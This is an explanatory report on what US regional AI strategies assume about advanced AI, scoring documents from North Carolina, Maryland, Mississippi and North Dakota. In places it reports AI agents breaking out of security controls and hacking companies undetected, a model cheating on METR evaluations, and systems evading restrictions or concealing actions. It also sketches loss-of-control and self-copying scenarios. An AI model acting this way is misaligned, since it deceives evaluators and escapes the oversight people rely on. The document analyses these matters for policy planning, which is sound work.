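# What state, provincial and city AI strategies assume about advanced AI, and what those governments can do about it

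## Who writes regional AI strategies, and the AI they have to plan for

A regional AI strategy is an official plan for artificial intelligence from a government below the national level, such as a US state, a Canadian or Chinese province, a German *Land* (federal state), an emirate like Dubai, or a city. These are usually called subnational governments. National plans get more attention, and 54 countries had published one by August 2025, according to *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025). But states and cities run many of the services in which people encounter AI, and they have been writing their own plans for most of a decade.

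Regional governments write AI strategies for mostly practical reasons. Klaus and Polsky (2023), in *Subnational Practices in AI Policy*, a working guide for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew on workshops with officials from California, Utah, Catalonia, Boston, Barcelona and elsewhere. They found that most of these governments wanted to provide efficient services that the public trusts, avoid biased or secretive uses of AI, have some influence over the companies that sell it, and attract AI business to their area. Some cities were already trying out chatbots and AI for traffic management, some were still consulting their staff, and others had decided to wait. Klaus and Polsky also found that local officials borrowed from national and international frameworks but had no say in them.

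Governors' speeches at the start of 2026 covered similar themes, along with electricity bills. According to Route Fifty's *What governors said about tech in their state of the state addresses*, Mike Kehoe of Missouri declared his state "open for AI", and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania told data centre developers to generate their own power or pay for the new supply they need. Wes Moore of Maryland announced $4 million for hands-on AI training for workers and said that AI would soon help residents navigate benefits programmes. His remark that "a few years ago, AI could barely put together a coherent sentence" was about past progress, but no other governor quoted in the article came closer to discussing how capable AI is becoming.

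### The kinds of document, and how binding each is

A "strategy document" here means any official text that sets out a government's plan for AI. The six common kinds differ sharply in legal force.

| Kind | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A government or one of its departments | Nobody in law; it is a public promise | New York City's AI Strategy, 2021 |
| Roadmap | Usually an agency, with steps and dates | Nobody in law, though missed dates are easy to spot | The plan for tougher AI laws that California's governor requested in September 2026 |
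| Task-force report | Experts or officials whom a government appoints | Nobody; it is advice | California's expert report on frontier AI, 2025 |
| Legislative study | A committee or working group of lawmakers | Nobody; it often comes before a bill | The working group that Connecticut's legislature set up in 2023 |
| Executive order | A governor or mayor | The agencies under that person, until a successor revokes it | California's Executive Order N-9-26, 2026 |
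| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope, companies included | California's Senate Bill 53, 2025 |

Most of what regional governments produce on AI is advice. Dawson and colleagues counted 34 US states that were studying AI in mid-2025, 24 through a special group and 10 through a standing committee. They also counted 260 AI measures in the 2025 legislative sessions by late June, of which 22 had passed. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, used a broader definition, covered the whole year, and counted more than 1,000 bills and roughly 100 new laws. Trackers define AI bills differently, but in both counts no more than about one in ten became law.

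Executive orders can do less than they appear to. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. Its operative part consists of three deadlines for a single state agency, and it requires nothing of AI companies. Most of the press coverage was about a "kill switch" for advanced models, but the order only required the agency to send the governor recommendations on the subject. A closing clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the state in court.

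A document's title also doesn't always show how binding it is. Barcelona's 2021 strategy contains purchasing rules that ban certain high-risk uses of AI in the city's own services, which is much firmer than what most strategies contain. Connecticut's 2023 statute requires state agencies to list the AI they use, but another part only sets up a discussion group. Statutes can change before they take effect. Colorado's lawmakers passed a sweeping AI law in 2024, postponed it in 2025, and by early 2026 had a task force's proposed amendments before them.

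### How the documents changed

The first plans were about data and attracting researchers. Amsterdam's Digital City Agenda of 2020 proposed collecting less personal data and banning the tracking of people through Wi-Fi. New York City's strategy of 2021 covered data infrastructure, the city's own uses of AI, governance, outside partnerships, and business and education, and the city published a primer on AI alongside it. Catalonia's strategy, which Klaus and Polsky list under 2023, similarly covers support for local research and companies, promotion of the Catalan language, and links with regions such as Scotland and Québec. An atlas of city AI projects that Klaus and Polsky consulted held 165 initiatives from 63 cities, but few of those cities had an overall strategy.

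When chatbots arrived at the end of 2022, city employees started using them before anybody had written rules. Boston responded with interim guidelines that encouraged staff to experiment, gave tips on writing prompts and made each user responsible for checking the result. San José told employees not to put anything into a chatbot that the public should not see. Seattle required a member of staff to review AI output before it went live. Maine's technology office instead prohibited AI on state business for at least six months. All of these policies dealt with the government's own use of AI. Klaus and Polsky made the same point in December 2023, and observed that national governments were taking the lead on catastrophic risk. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that the largest group of state AI bills in 2025, a fifth of the total, still dealt with how agencies buy and use AI, and that states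 otherwise targeted harms that are easy to see, such as deepfakes and fraud.

California departed most visibly from this division of labour. Governor Newsom vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led to Senate Bill 53, a law on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable AI of its time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier statutes in New York and Illinois as well. In September 2026, after news that AI agents had broken out of their makers' security controls and hacked other companies, Newsom issued his order. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) traces it in part to the bill he had vetoed. Two months later his administration published recommendations that include giving the state the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

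This does not show a general turn among subnational governments. In *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*, Curi (2026) attributes the order partly to presidential politics, because Newsom is a likely candidate and Democratic contenders have seized on public alarm about AI while Washington is at a stalemate. The other governor's order in the news that week, from Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, tightened standards for data centres, as Teale (2026) reported in *Governors take major actions on AI*.

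### What AI can do in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR updated its figures on 20 November in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press accounts that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

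Models do worse at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own everyday tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, the two leading models scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

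At this doubling rate, a three-year strategy published this month would span ten doublings. The length of task AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold, from a week's work to some twenty years' worth. That isn't a forecast, because the tasks measured are ones where a computer can check the answer, and Fithian's analysis shows that equal multiples are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But assuming that AI will stay as it is on a plan's publication date is also a prediction, and so far it has been wrong every time.

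### AGI, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. A town hall could use one such system for its accounts this week, planning appeals the next and a new school curriculum after that, with results as good as a competent employee's each time. People disagree about whether AGI already exists. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick has called Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", where "jagged" means brilliant at some things and poor at others. Epoch's results fit that description reasonably well. People can look at the same scores and disagree about whether a system is AGI, because some think such gaps disqualify it and others don't.

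Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A system would qualify if it could out-argue the country's best lawyers, design better bridges than its best engineers and find treatments that its best medical researchers had missed. Since September 2026, US federal agencies have also used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so in a federal document the phrase may refer to something as simple as a scheduling assistant.

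Recursive self-improvement is AI designing and building its own more capable successors with little or no human work. For example, a model writes the code for a better model, chooses the experiments and runs the training, and the new model then does the same job faster. The California governor's announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes it as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". The announced recommendations include a state power to cap recursive self-improvement.

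Current AI research is some way short of that, because people still direct the work, but AI already speeds it up. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with an older one got in eight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to the summary by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues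 still brought their forecasts forward in response. They now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows progress, at some point in 2027 an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human ones working without AI.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent running a power company's network might keep operating after engineers order it to stop, because it has already copied itself to other machines. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines the term more broadly, as cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The term already appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice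 for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers have no shared understanding of what it means. Newsom's September order, for instance, asked for reporting rules to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" after agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Those incidents probably count under RAND's definition, but under the narrower one they count only if nobody could stop the agents once somebody had noticed.

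"Human oversight" is a far more common phrase in government documents, and it usually means something much weaker, that a person reviews a decision. A 2025 Montana law requires a human in a "responsible position" to review certain decisions and recommendations that state and local government make with AI. Seattle has a similar rule for its staff, and officials often call the arrangement a "human in the loop". For example, a caseworker might read an automated refusal of housing benefit, see that the income figure is wrong and overturn it. She can do that because the system sends her its work and waits. RAND uses "human oversight" to mean people's whole ability to constrain a system, so readers can't tell much from the phrase alone about which problem the writers had in mind. Review is a good protection against wrong answers, but not against an agent that has stopped taking instructions, because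 that agent won't submit its work for review.

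## How to find what a strategy assumes about AI capability, dates and risk

Phrases like "human oversight" can mean very different things, so a reader has to look beyond the wording to what the government plans to do. Almost every plan depends on implied assumptions, which are beliefs that the document does not state but that the plan needs in order to make sense. For example, a city that budgets for five years of courses in writing chatbot prompts is assuming that people will still be writing prompts in five years.

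Seven checks, done in this order, bring most of these beliefs out.

1. Find the definition of AI. Somebody who defines it as software that makes predictions or recommendations has in mind a system that hands a person an answer. A definition that includes software acting on its own leaves room for agents.
2. List the example uses, and mark the ones that have a date or a budget.
3. Find every forecast, then find out who made it, when, and what they counted.
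4. Write down the delivery dates and count the months from publication.
5. Find the date of the next review. Writers who plan for five years without one are assuming either that AI will change little or that somebody will step in when it does.
6. Look for money and named owners. An action with neither is mostly a wish, and it's weak evidence of what the government really expects.
7. Write down the gravest harm in the document, and check whether anybody has the job of dealing with it.

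### Two scales for comparing documents

Answers to seven questions are hard to compare across dozens of documents, so it helps to reduce them to two scores from 0 to 4. The capability level describes the AI a government is planning for, and the safety level describes the most serious risk it names. Neither scale is a standard among governments or researchers, and another reader could reasonably define the levels differently.

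| Capability level | AI the government plans for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None stated | No action depends on what AI can do |
| 1 | Tools that help staff | Every action would still make sense if AI only ever drafted, searched, summarised and answered routine questions |
| 2 | Systems that take over many work tasks | At least one action would be pointless unless AI replaced people in a good deal of paid work, such as retraining for workers who lose their jobs to it |
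| 3 | Agents that work for days unsupervised | At least one action would be pointless unless AI did long jobs with nobody checking each step, such as limits on what an agent may do overnight |
| 4 | AI that surpasses human experts or builds its successors | At least one action would be pointless without such AI, such as a cap on recursive self-improvement |

Only actions count here. A preface about AI changing everything scores nothing, because it commits nobody to anything.

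| Safety level | Gravest risk named | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No harm from AI appears |
| 1 | Error, bias and privacy | The worst case is a wrong, unfair or intrusive result, such as a mistaken refusal of benefits |
| 2 | Misuse and cyberattack | People use AI to defraud, deceive or attack others, or they attack the AI system itself |
| 3 | Catastrophic harm | AI contributes to mass deaths or to damage on the scale of a major disaster |
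| 4 | Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system |

A harm counts towards the safety level if the strategy explains it or makes someone responsible for preventing it. A harm mentioned only in passing goes in a note beside the number. The two scales are independent, so a government that uses AI only to summarise letters might still have a serious plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

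### North Carolina's roadmap

The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* is a good document to practise on because it is recent, detailed and fairly ordinary. Governor Josh Stein created the council in September 2025, and it released the roadmap on 1 July 2026, according to *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026), a press release from the state's information technology department (NCDIT). The roadmap has 17 goals: eight under the heading Protect, four under Prepare and five under Transform. The goals contain 25 recommendations, each with owners and a completion date.

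The council explains "compute" and "synthetic datasets" but never defines AI, so readers have to rely more on its example uses to work out what it means by the term.

Most of those uses are modest. North Carolina already has a chatbot that helps people file unemployment claims and another that helps staff buy IT. Its motor vehicle offices hope that AI, along with other measures, will cut the average wait from 110 minutes to 15. The council wants to add a single AI-assisted portal for public services and an internal marketplace of approved tools. AI agents have a minor role, mainly as something for agencies to try out in secure test environments by December 2027. The council describes AI in government as a way of "augmenting workers" and wants a person to make every final decision on benefits. Based on these uses alone, the roadmap would be at capability level 1.

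The plans for the wider workforce assume more capable AI. By December 2028 the council wants a statewide programme that finds the workers most at risk of losing their jobs to AI and moves them into new ones. By March 2027 it wants a package of policies that includes discouraging layoffs, paying partial benefits to people on reduced hours, and possibly raising the limits on disaster unemployment insurance for "significant, AI-related workforce disruptions". Disaster insurance would be unnecessary if AI were only a better search tool, so these plans put the roadmap at capability level 2.

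The council expects AI to replace workers in the wider economy, but the state's own agencies use it only to assist their staff. This may be deliberate, since one of the council's principles is that technology should augment workers and not replace them. But the council doesn't explain how agencies would stick to that principle if the tools became able to do the whole job.

The roadmap's plans for young workers rest on two bigger unstated assumptions, that junior jobs will survive and that the skills employers choose in 2027 will be worth having when the students graduate. The council reports that US postings for entry-level positions have dropped 35% since 2023, partly because companies give routine junior work to AI. Its remedy is a better route into those positions. Ten employers would help define a standard set of AI skills, and colleges would teach it, by June 2028. The council also wants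 more than 50,000 residents to earn credentials in AI skills by September 2028. Both assumptions could hold, but the drop in postings, reported on the same page, is evidence against the first, and the roadmap has no plan for what to do if the jobs keep disappearing.

### Two forecasts and what the council left out

The council introduces its workforce plans by saying that AI will transform about half of US jobs by 2029 and displace 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030. It doesn't name a source for either figure in the text, but the links at the foot of the page lead to a 2026 article by the Boston Consulting Group and a summary of the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*.

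The consultants' article is titled *AI will reshape more jobs than it replaces*, but the council left out the comparison with jobs replaced. A "transformed" job may be one where the same person does much the same work with different software. Because the figure comes just before a sentence about displacement, a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of mass unemployment.

The 92 million figure is worse, because it covers jobs displaced by everything that employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected to change the labour market by 2030, including ageing populations, the move to clean energy, trade conflicts and slow growth as well as AI. The same report forecast 170 million new jobs, for a net gain of 78 million. It attributed about 9 million of the lost jobs and 11 million of the new ones to AI and information processing. So the council overstated the Forum's estimate of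 displacement from AI roughly tenfold and left out the gains.

The actions that follow don't show that the council is especially alarmed about AI, because a cautious state might take them anyway. The forecasts it chose are more informative. Both figures are about employment, and the most prominent other projection in the roadmap is Duke Energy's for electricity demand. The council does not cite a forecast, or even a measurement, of what AI systems will be able to do by the time its programmes finish.

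### Dates, reviews, money and owners

The first deadline, for statewide standards on trustworthy AI, was September 2026. Twelve of the 25 recommendations are due by June 2027. The last two, including the programme for displaced workers, are due in December 2028, which is 29 months after publication.

The council will meet every quarter for the first year and publish a second report in June 2027, 11 months after the first. It also wants officials to reassess the risks of government AI twice a year. So it expects AI to change, but it assumes that a yearly correction is fast enough. The council could still rewrite the 13 recommendations that fall due after the second report.

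The published entries give owners and dates but no funding sources, although according to the executive summary the council has identified them. The co-chairs write that the state will have to move existing funds around and, for some recommendations, look for more. The state's Department of Information Technology owns or co-owns 16 of the 25 recommendations, and three more depend on the legislature. If AI advances faster than expected, one department will have to change most of the plan, with a budget that outsiders can't see.

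### Which emergencies Goal 6 covers

Goal 6 of the roadmap, on contingency plans, comes closest to addressing the dangers of advanced AI. In its background paragraph, the council warns of "autonomous agents that can be manipulated or go rogue". It adds that because AI services share data feeds and cloud providers, one failure could spread to several of them at once.

The recommendation that follows is narrower. It calls for a plan to keep critical AI systems running in a crisis, which it lists as "system outages, failures, or attacks". By September 2027 the IT department, the Department of Public Safety and the National Guard are to decide which systems matter most and how to recover them, with backups where possible. They are also to write procedures for bypassing or overriding an AI system and train staff to do critical work by hand.

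The council is mostly planning for outages of AI services that people depend on. Some of this planning would also help with a rogue agent, because an agency whose staff can do the work by hand can switch its AI off and keep working. Backups might not help, since restoring a misbehaving agent from a copy could restart the problem.

The plan does not cover other emergencies, such as an agent that resists being overridden, an agent that has escaped from a private company and is attacking a hospital in Charlotte, or a person who uses AI to design a pathogen. Goal 7 does cover AI-assisted cyberattacks, through monitoring and shared warnings, with a deadline of June 2027. The order of the deadlines is also slightly awkward, because the marketplace where agencies can find and deploy AI tools is due in December 2026, nine months before the plan for what to do when critical tools fail.

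On this evidence, the roadmap gets a safety level of 2, with a note that it mentions rogue agents. It doesn't get a 3 because the plan gives nobody the job of dealing with a disaster that AI causes outside the state's own systems. A generous reader might still argue for 3, because the council calls systemic failure "a significant threat to public safety and economic stability".

### How far AI could move before December 2028

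The council's dates are easier to interpret alongside a measure of how quickly AI is changing. The usual one is METR's time horizon, which measures software tasks by how long they take people. A rough calculation needs only a starting length and a doubling time. Over a given period, the length grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings in that period.

Suppose the starting task length is 12 hours, which was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days (roughly seven months) for the period since 2019 and 131 days (roughly four months) for the period since 2023. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles 7.25 times in the 29 months to December 2028, growing about 150-fold to about 1,800 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it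 doubles only 4.1 times and reaches about 210 hours.

These inputs are already out of date. The November 2026 figures are a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, and starting from them leaves 24 months, or 6.7 doublings.

| Inputs | Starting length | Doubling time | Time to December 2028 | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 12 hours | 7 months | 29 months | 18-fold | 210 hours, about five weeks of work |
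| Trend since 2023 | 12 hours | 4 months | 29 months | 150-fold | 1,800 hours, most of a working year |
| Figures from November 2026 | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 24 months | 100-fold | 4,000 hours, about two working years |

So the newest inputs give the largest result even though they project five fewer months ahead. Some of the difference may come from a change in the test, since Newsroom America reported that METR added much longer tasks in November. The same arithmetic works for the review date. Over the 11 months between the council's two reports, task length would grow about threefold at the slow rate and nearly sevenfold if it doubled every four months.

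One reason not to treat any of this as a forecast is that the starting point is uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate. With that range, the four-month calculation gives anything from 800 to 10,000 hours, rather than 1,800. The interval is wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its older set of tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in that set take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

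Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. Five days before North Carolina published its roadmap, METR reported that it could not produce a solid figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives the figure as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The unevenness that Fithian found is mostly confined to tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which is mildly reassuring for tasks of several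 hours. Neither analysis supports conclusions about tasks of 1,800 hours, which are over a hundred times longer than the range that the older tasks measured reliably.

A 12-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, 12 hours. The model may finish such a task in a fraction of that time, and METR (2026) stressed in a note on the measure's limits that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and North Carolina's benefits offices do very little work like that.

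Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between such tests and real work is enormous. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with an estimate of the task length the best models should manage at 80% reliability. He derived the estimate by converting Epoch AI's index of model capability into METR's hours. For 1 September 2026 it was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

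This is the best evidence against extrapolating from the chart, and it has some support. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. But Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, whose models may be well ahead, and converting from one index to another adds error. His figures suggest that the hours in the table are far too high for ordinary work, but they are weaker evidence about whether models will eventually reach those hours on such work.

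The calculation may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. It assumes a constant doubling time, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's study of Anthropic found progress speeding up, with no sign yet of a bottleneck. Experts have also tended to guess low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the top of her likely range. By March she had written that the prediction was much too conservative, and by November the measurement was around 40 hours.

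A planner can't settle this argument and doesn't need to. It's more useful to check whether an action would make sense across the whole range, from Naam's 12 minutes to the table's 4,000 hours. Training staff to run critical services by hand clearly would. So would counting AI-related layoffs, because the data would show which scenario the state is in. The route into entry-level jobs looks sensible near the bottom of the range and doubtful near the top, so the council should review it most closely in June 2027.

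### Where this kind of reading goes wrong

Counting words is the quickest way to compare documents, but it misleads. A search of North Carolina's roadmap for "AGI" or "superintelligence" finds nothing, and a reader who stopped there would miss the disaster insurance. A search for "safety" finds plenty, but much of it is about children online, public safety or the worker safety net. The council also proposes to give universities and startups computing power in exchange for "AI safety research", but doesn't explain what that research would be, and it might mean preventing loss of control or testing chatbots for bias.

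"Super Intelligence" is the new federal name for all AI, but California has refused to adopt it, so the term could mean ordinary software in a federal grant notice and AI beyond any human expert in a California document. Other states apply for federal money and often copy federal wording, so the term may also appear in state plans that are only about ordinary AI. The easiest check is to replace it with "AI" and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. For example, a plan to "use Super Intelligence to shorten queues" assumes only capability level 1. North Carolina's roadmap came out before the name changed, but its second report will come out after.

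Borrowed forecasts need similar care. Officials often cite whatever figure is available, and the council's 92 million shows how much of the original forecast may be lost when it is quoted. A forecast counts as the writers' own belief only if some action depends on it. By that test, the council believed that jobs would be lost, because it planned for displaced workers, but the exact number doesn't count as its belief, because nothing in the plan would change if it were 9 million.

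A strategy's omissions are the hardest part to interpret. North Carolina's roadmap doesn't cover frontier developers, catastrophic harm or AI that improves itself, but that doesn't necessarily mean the council thinks AI will stall. Stein's executive order asked for advice on "AI strategy, policy, and training", with the aim of leading the nation in AI literacy, governance and deployment. The council's members include a state health-care and labour representative, school and college officials, legislators, and executives from firms such as SAS and Bank of America. A council with that brief would probably write about schools, jobs and services whatever its members believed about superintelligence.

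Before drawing conclusions from a gap, it helps to read the order or law that commissioned the strategy, and then the same government's other publications. If neither the mandate nor any other document assigns responsibility for severe risks, the omission is evidence about the government as a whole, though still weak evidence about the people who wrote the strategy.

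## What US state and city documents assume

US states and cities mostly plan for AI that helps their own staff or takes some of their residents' jobs. Applying the seven checks to nine texts from 2023 to December 2026 turned up only one action that depends on AI being more capable than that, in an order by Oregon's governor. Worry about losing control of AI is more common, but so far governments have responded mainly by asking people to study the problem.

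The chatbot rules that Boston, San José and Seattle wrote in 2023 all treated AI as something an employee consults and then checks, which is capability level 1, the lowest. The worst outcomes they guarded against were wrong answers and leaked information, which is safety level 1. The cities may have changed their view in the three years since, but the rules are a useful baseline because several states were planning for much the same AI long after 2023.

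In its *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap*, a memorandum to the governor and legislature, the Maryland Governor's AI Subcabinet described 2024 as a year for laying foundations and 2025 as one for experiments. *Maryland's AI Strategy* said that AI use in state government was still "relatively minimal" and that existing risk management had been enough until then. Officials planned to improve the state's data, run more trials and study AI in schools, health care, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. These plans make sense if AI only drafts and searches, so the strategy is at capability level 1, and the cybersecurity work puts it at safety level 2. The strategy planned only one year ahead, which sensibly avoided relying on a forecast but also meant that officials didn't have to consider what AI would be like in 2028.

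### Mississippi's first report

The 2025 act that created Mississippi's AI task force includes a finding by the legislature that AI "cannot replace human creativity and involvement". Governments rarely state an assumption about AI's capabilities so openly. The Mississippi Artificial Intelligence Regulation Task Force's first report to lawmakers, *Report One* (2026), dated 13 January, makes a similar assumption.

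The task force lists ChatGPT as an example of "narrow AI", alongside Siri, Alexa and facial recognition, and describes such systems as limited to "a single area of expertise". That description fits ChatGPT poorly, since by January 2026 people were using it for legal drafting, programming, medical questions and homework.

Its account of AGI has a similar problem. The task force calls AGI a theoretical concept "as of March 30, 2025", more than nine months before the report came out. It says an AGI agent, unlike today's generative AI, could use tools, act on its own conclusions and work across several systems. Companies were already selling agents that did all of that. A dozen pages later, the task force cites a McKinsey survey in which 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an AI agent somewhere in the business, and it describes a Mastercard test of agents that shop for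 customers. The task force also expected AGI to have human-like understanding, so it would probably still have denied that AGI existed, but it doesn't seem to have noticed that existing agents already met the other half of its test.

The task force expects people to feel the benefits of AI more "in the next five to ten years", as organisations try it out and expand what works. This is a reasonable forecast about adoption, since only 7% of organisations in the same McKinsey survey had fully deployed AI. The task force also compares AI to electrification and broadband, which spread slowly and did much the same thing throughout. This comparison leaves out that AI changes while people are adopting it.

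The state's actions fit an expectation that AI will advance slowly. The governor's office gave $7.1 million to a Gulf Coast community college in 2024 to expand a statewide AI training network, and in 2025 the governor announced another $9.1 million for AI programmes at eight universities and colleges. State agencies had 63 active and planned AI projects in the 2024 financial year and 232 in the next. When officials sorted the projects by type, they counted generative AI about 147 times and autonomous or robotic AI about five times. Teams of students also build prototypes for agencies, usually in six to eight weeks. All of these programmes would be worth running even if AI never did more than draft, search and summarise, so they belong at capability level 1.

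Two passages suggest higher expectations of AI. The task force writes that AI is "beginning to displace entry level workers", although none of the programmes it describes is for people who lose their jobs that way. Julie Jordan, a Mississippi State University adviser and non-voting member of the task force, warned that AI changes in months while schools and universities take several years to change their rules. She thinks the greatest risk to education may be that it can't adapt fast enough. One community college told the task force that it already revises parts of its curriculum every six to twelve months. However, some of the $9.1 million goes into endowments and new degrees, which are among the slowest ways for a university to respond.

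The report covers risks up to safety level 2. These include privacy, copyright, job losses, utility bills, AI-assisted ransomware, and a fraud in which staff at an engineering firm sent $25 million to criminals after seeing a deepfake of their finance chief. The task force has voting members from the National Guard and the state's homeland security office, who could have raised worse scenarios. Its non-voting advisers include people from Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, but nobody from a frontier developer.

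The task force was cautious partly for legal reasons. President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 setting up a federal team to sue states over AI laws that conflict with his policy, and most witnesses advised Mississippi to "wait and see". That advice would make sense whatever one thought about the future of AI, so the report's modest ambitions are weak evidence of what the task force's members believe about it. The task force will continue to report annually until it closes at the end of 2027.

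### North Dakota's evidence on human control

By July 2026, North Dakota had put the danger of losing control of AI on an official agenda. The chairman of Legislative Management, the committee that runs the legislature's work between sessions, assigned an interim committee to study state and federal AI law, federal attempts to override state law, economic opportunities, and "AI exceeding human control". The legislature's staff then wrote the committee a ten-page background memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026).

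This document has much stronger evidence than any other state document covered here. The staff say AI's ability to complete software tasks doubles about every four months. In 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its own codebase. Anthropic expects that by 2027 AI could do work that takes people weeks. Its co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successors without human help by 2028. The staff also summarise several incidents and experiments in which AI systems got around restrictions or concealed what they were doing.

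They made some mistakes with the numbers. They describe the four-month doubling as a change in the "rate" at which models complete tasks, but the length of the tasks is doubling. They write that Opus 3 completed its tasks "instantly", which the measurement doesn't show, and they leave out that the models succeed at tasks of the stated length only about half the time. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings. Over roughly two years, that is about one doubling every three months, which is faster than the four months in the same paragraph. The difference is probably within the error of the 12-hour estimate, but a legislator who checks the arithmetic might wonder which number to believe.

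Clark's 60% also needs some care because he is a founder of a company that sells AI and gains when people think its products are powerful, and the staff don't provide a second opinion. But Lifland and colleagues, who are independent forecasters, expect something similar in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

### Why the same memorandum calls these models narrow

On page 2, the staff define narrow AI as AI "trained to perform specific tasks" and give Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson and self-driving cars as examples. They put large language models in the same category, as a form of deep learning, and describe them as prediction machines that repeatedly guess the next word. This groups the kind of AI that they describe on page 9 as doing 12 hours of a programmer's work with Siri. The staff also write that language models work "across a wide variety of tasks", which contradicts classifying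 them as narrow AI.

The sources cited in the footnotes account for most of this. The definitions come from a 2024 article by the Global Tech Council and some introductory pages on IBM's website. The evidence about control comes largely from AI developers' publications, several of them only weeks or months old. The staff seem to have written the introduction from standard explainers and then a section on current events from current sources, without revising the introduction. Mississippi's task force used the same classification, including four types that run from "reactive machines" through "limited memory" and "theory of mind" to "self-aware" AI. This classification has been in introductory articles for years, and people find it when they look up the types of AI.

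The ladder does some harm in a study of human control because it ranks AI by how closely it resembles a human mind, with self-awareness at the top. A legislator could easily conclude that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious and that nothing on the market is close to that, and so watch for the wrong warning sign. But none of the incidents the staff describe required a conscious machine. A model that can find a weakness in its restrictions and has a reason to use it is enough.

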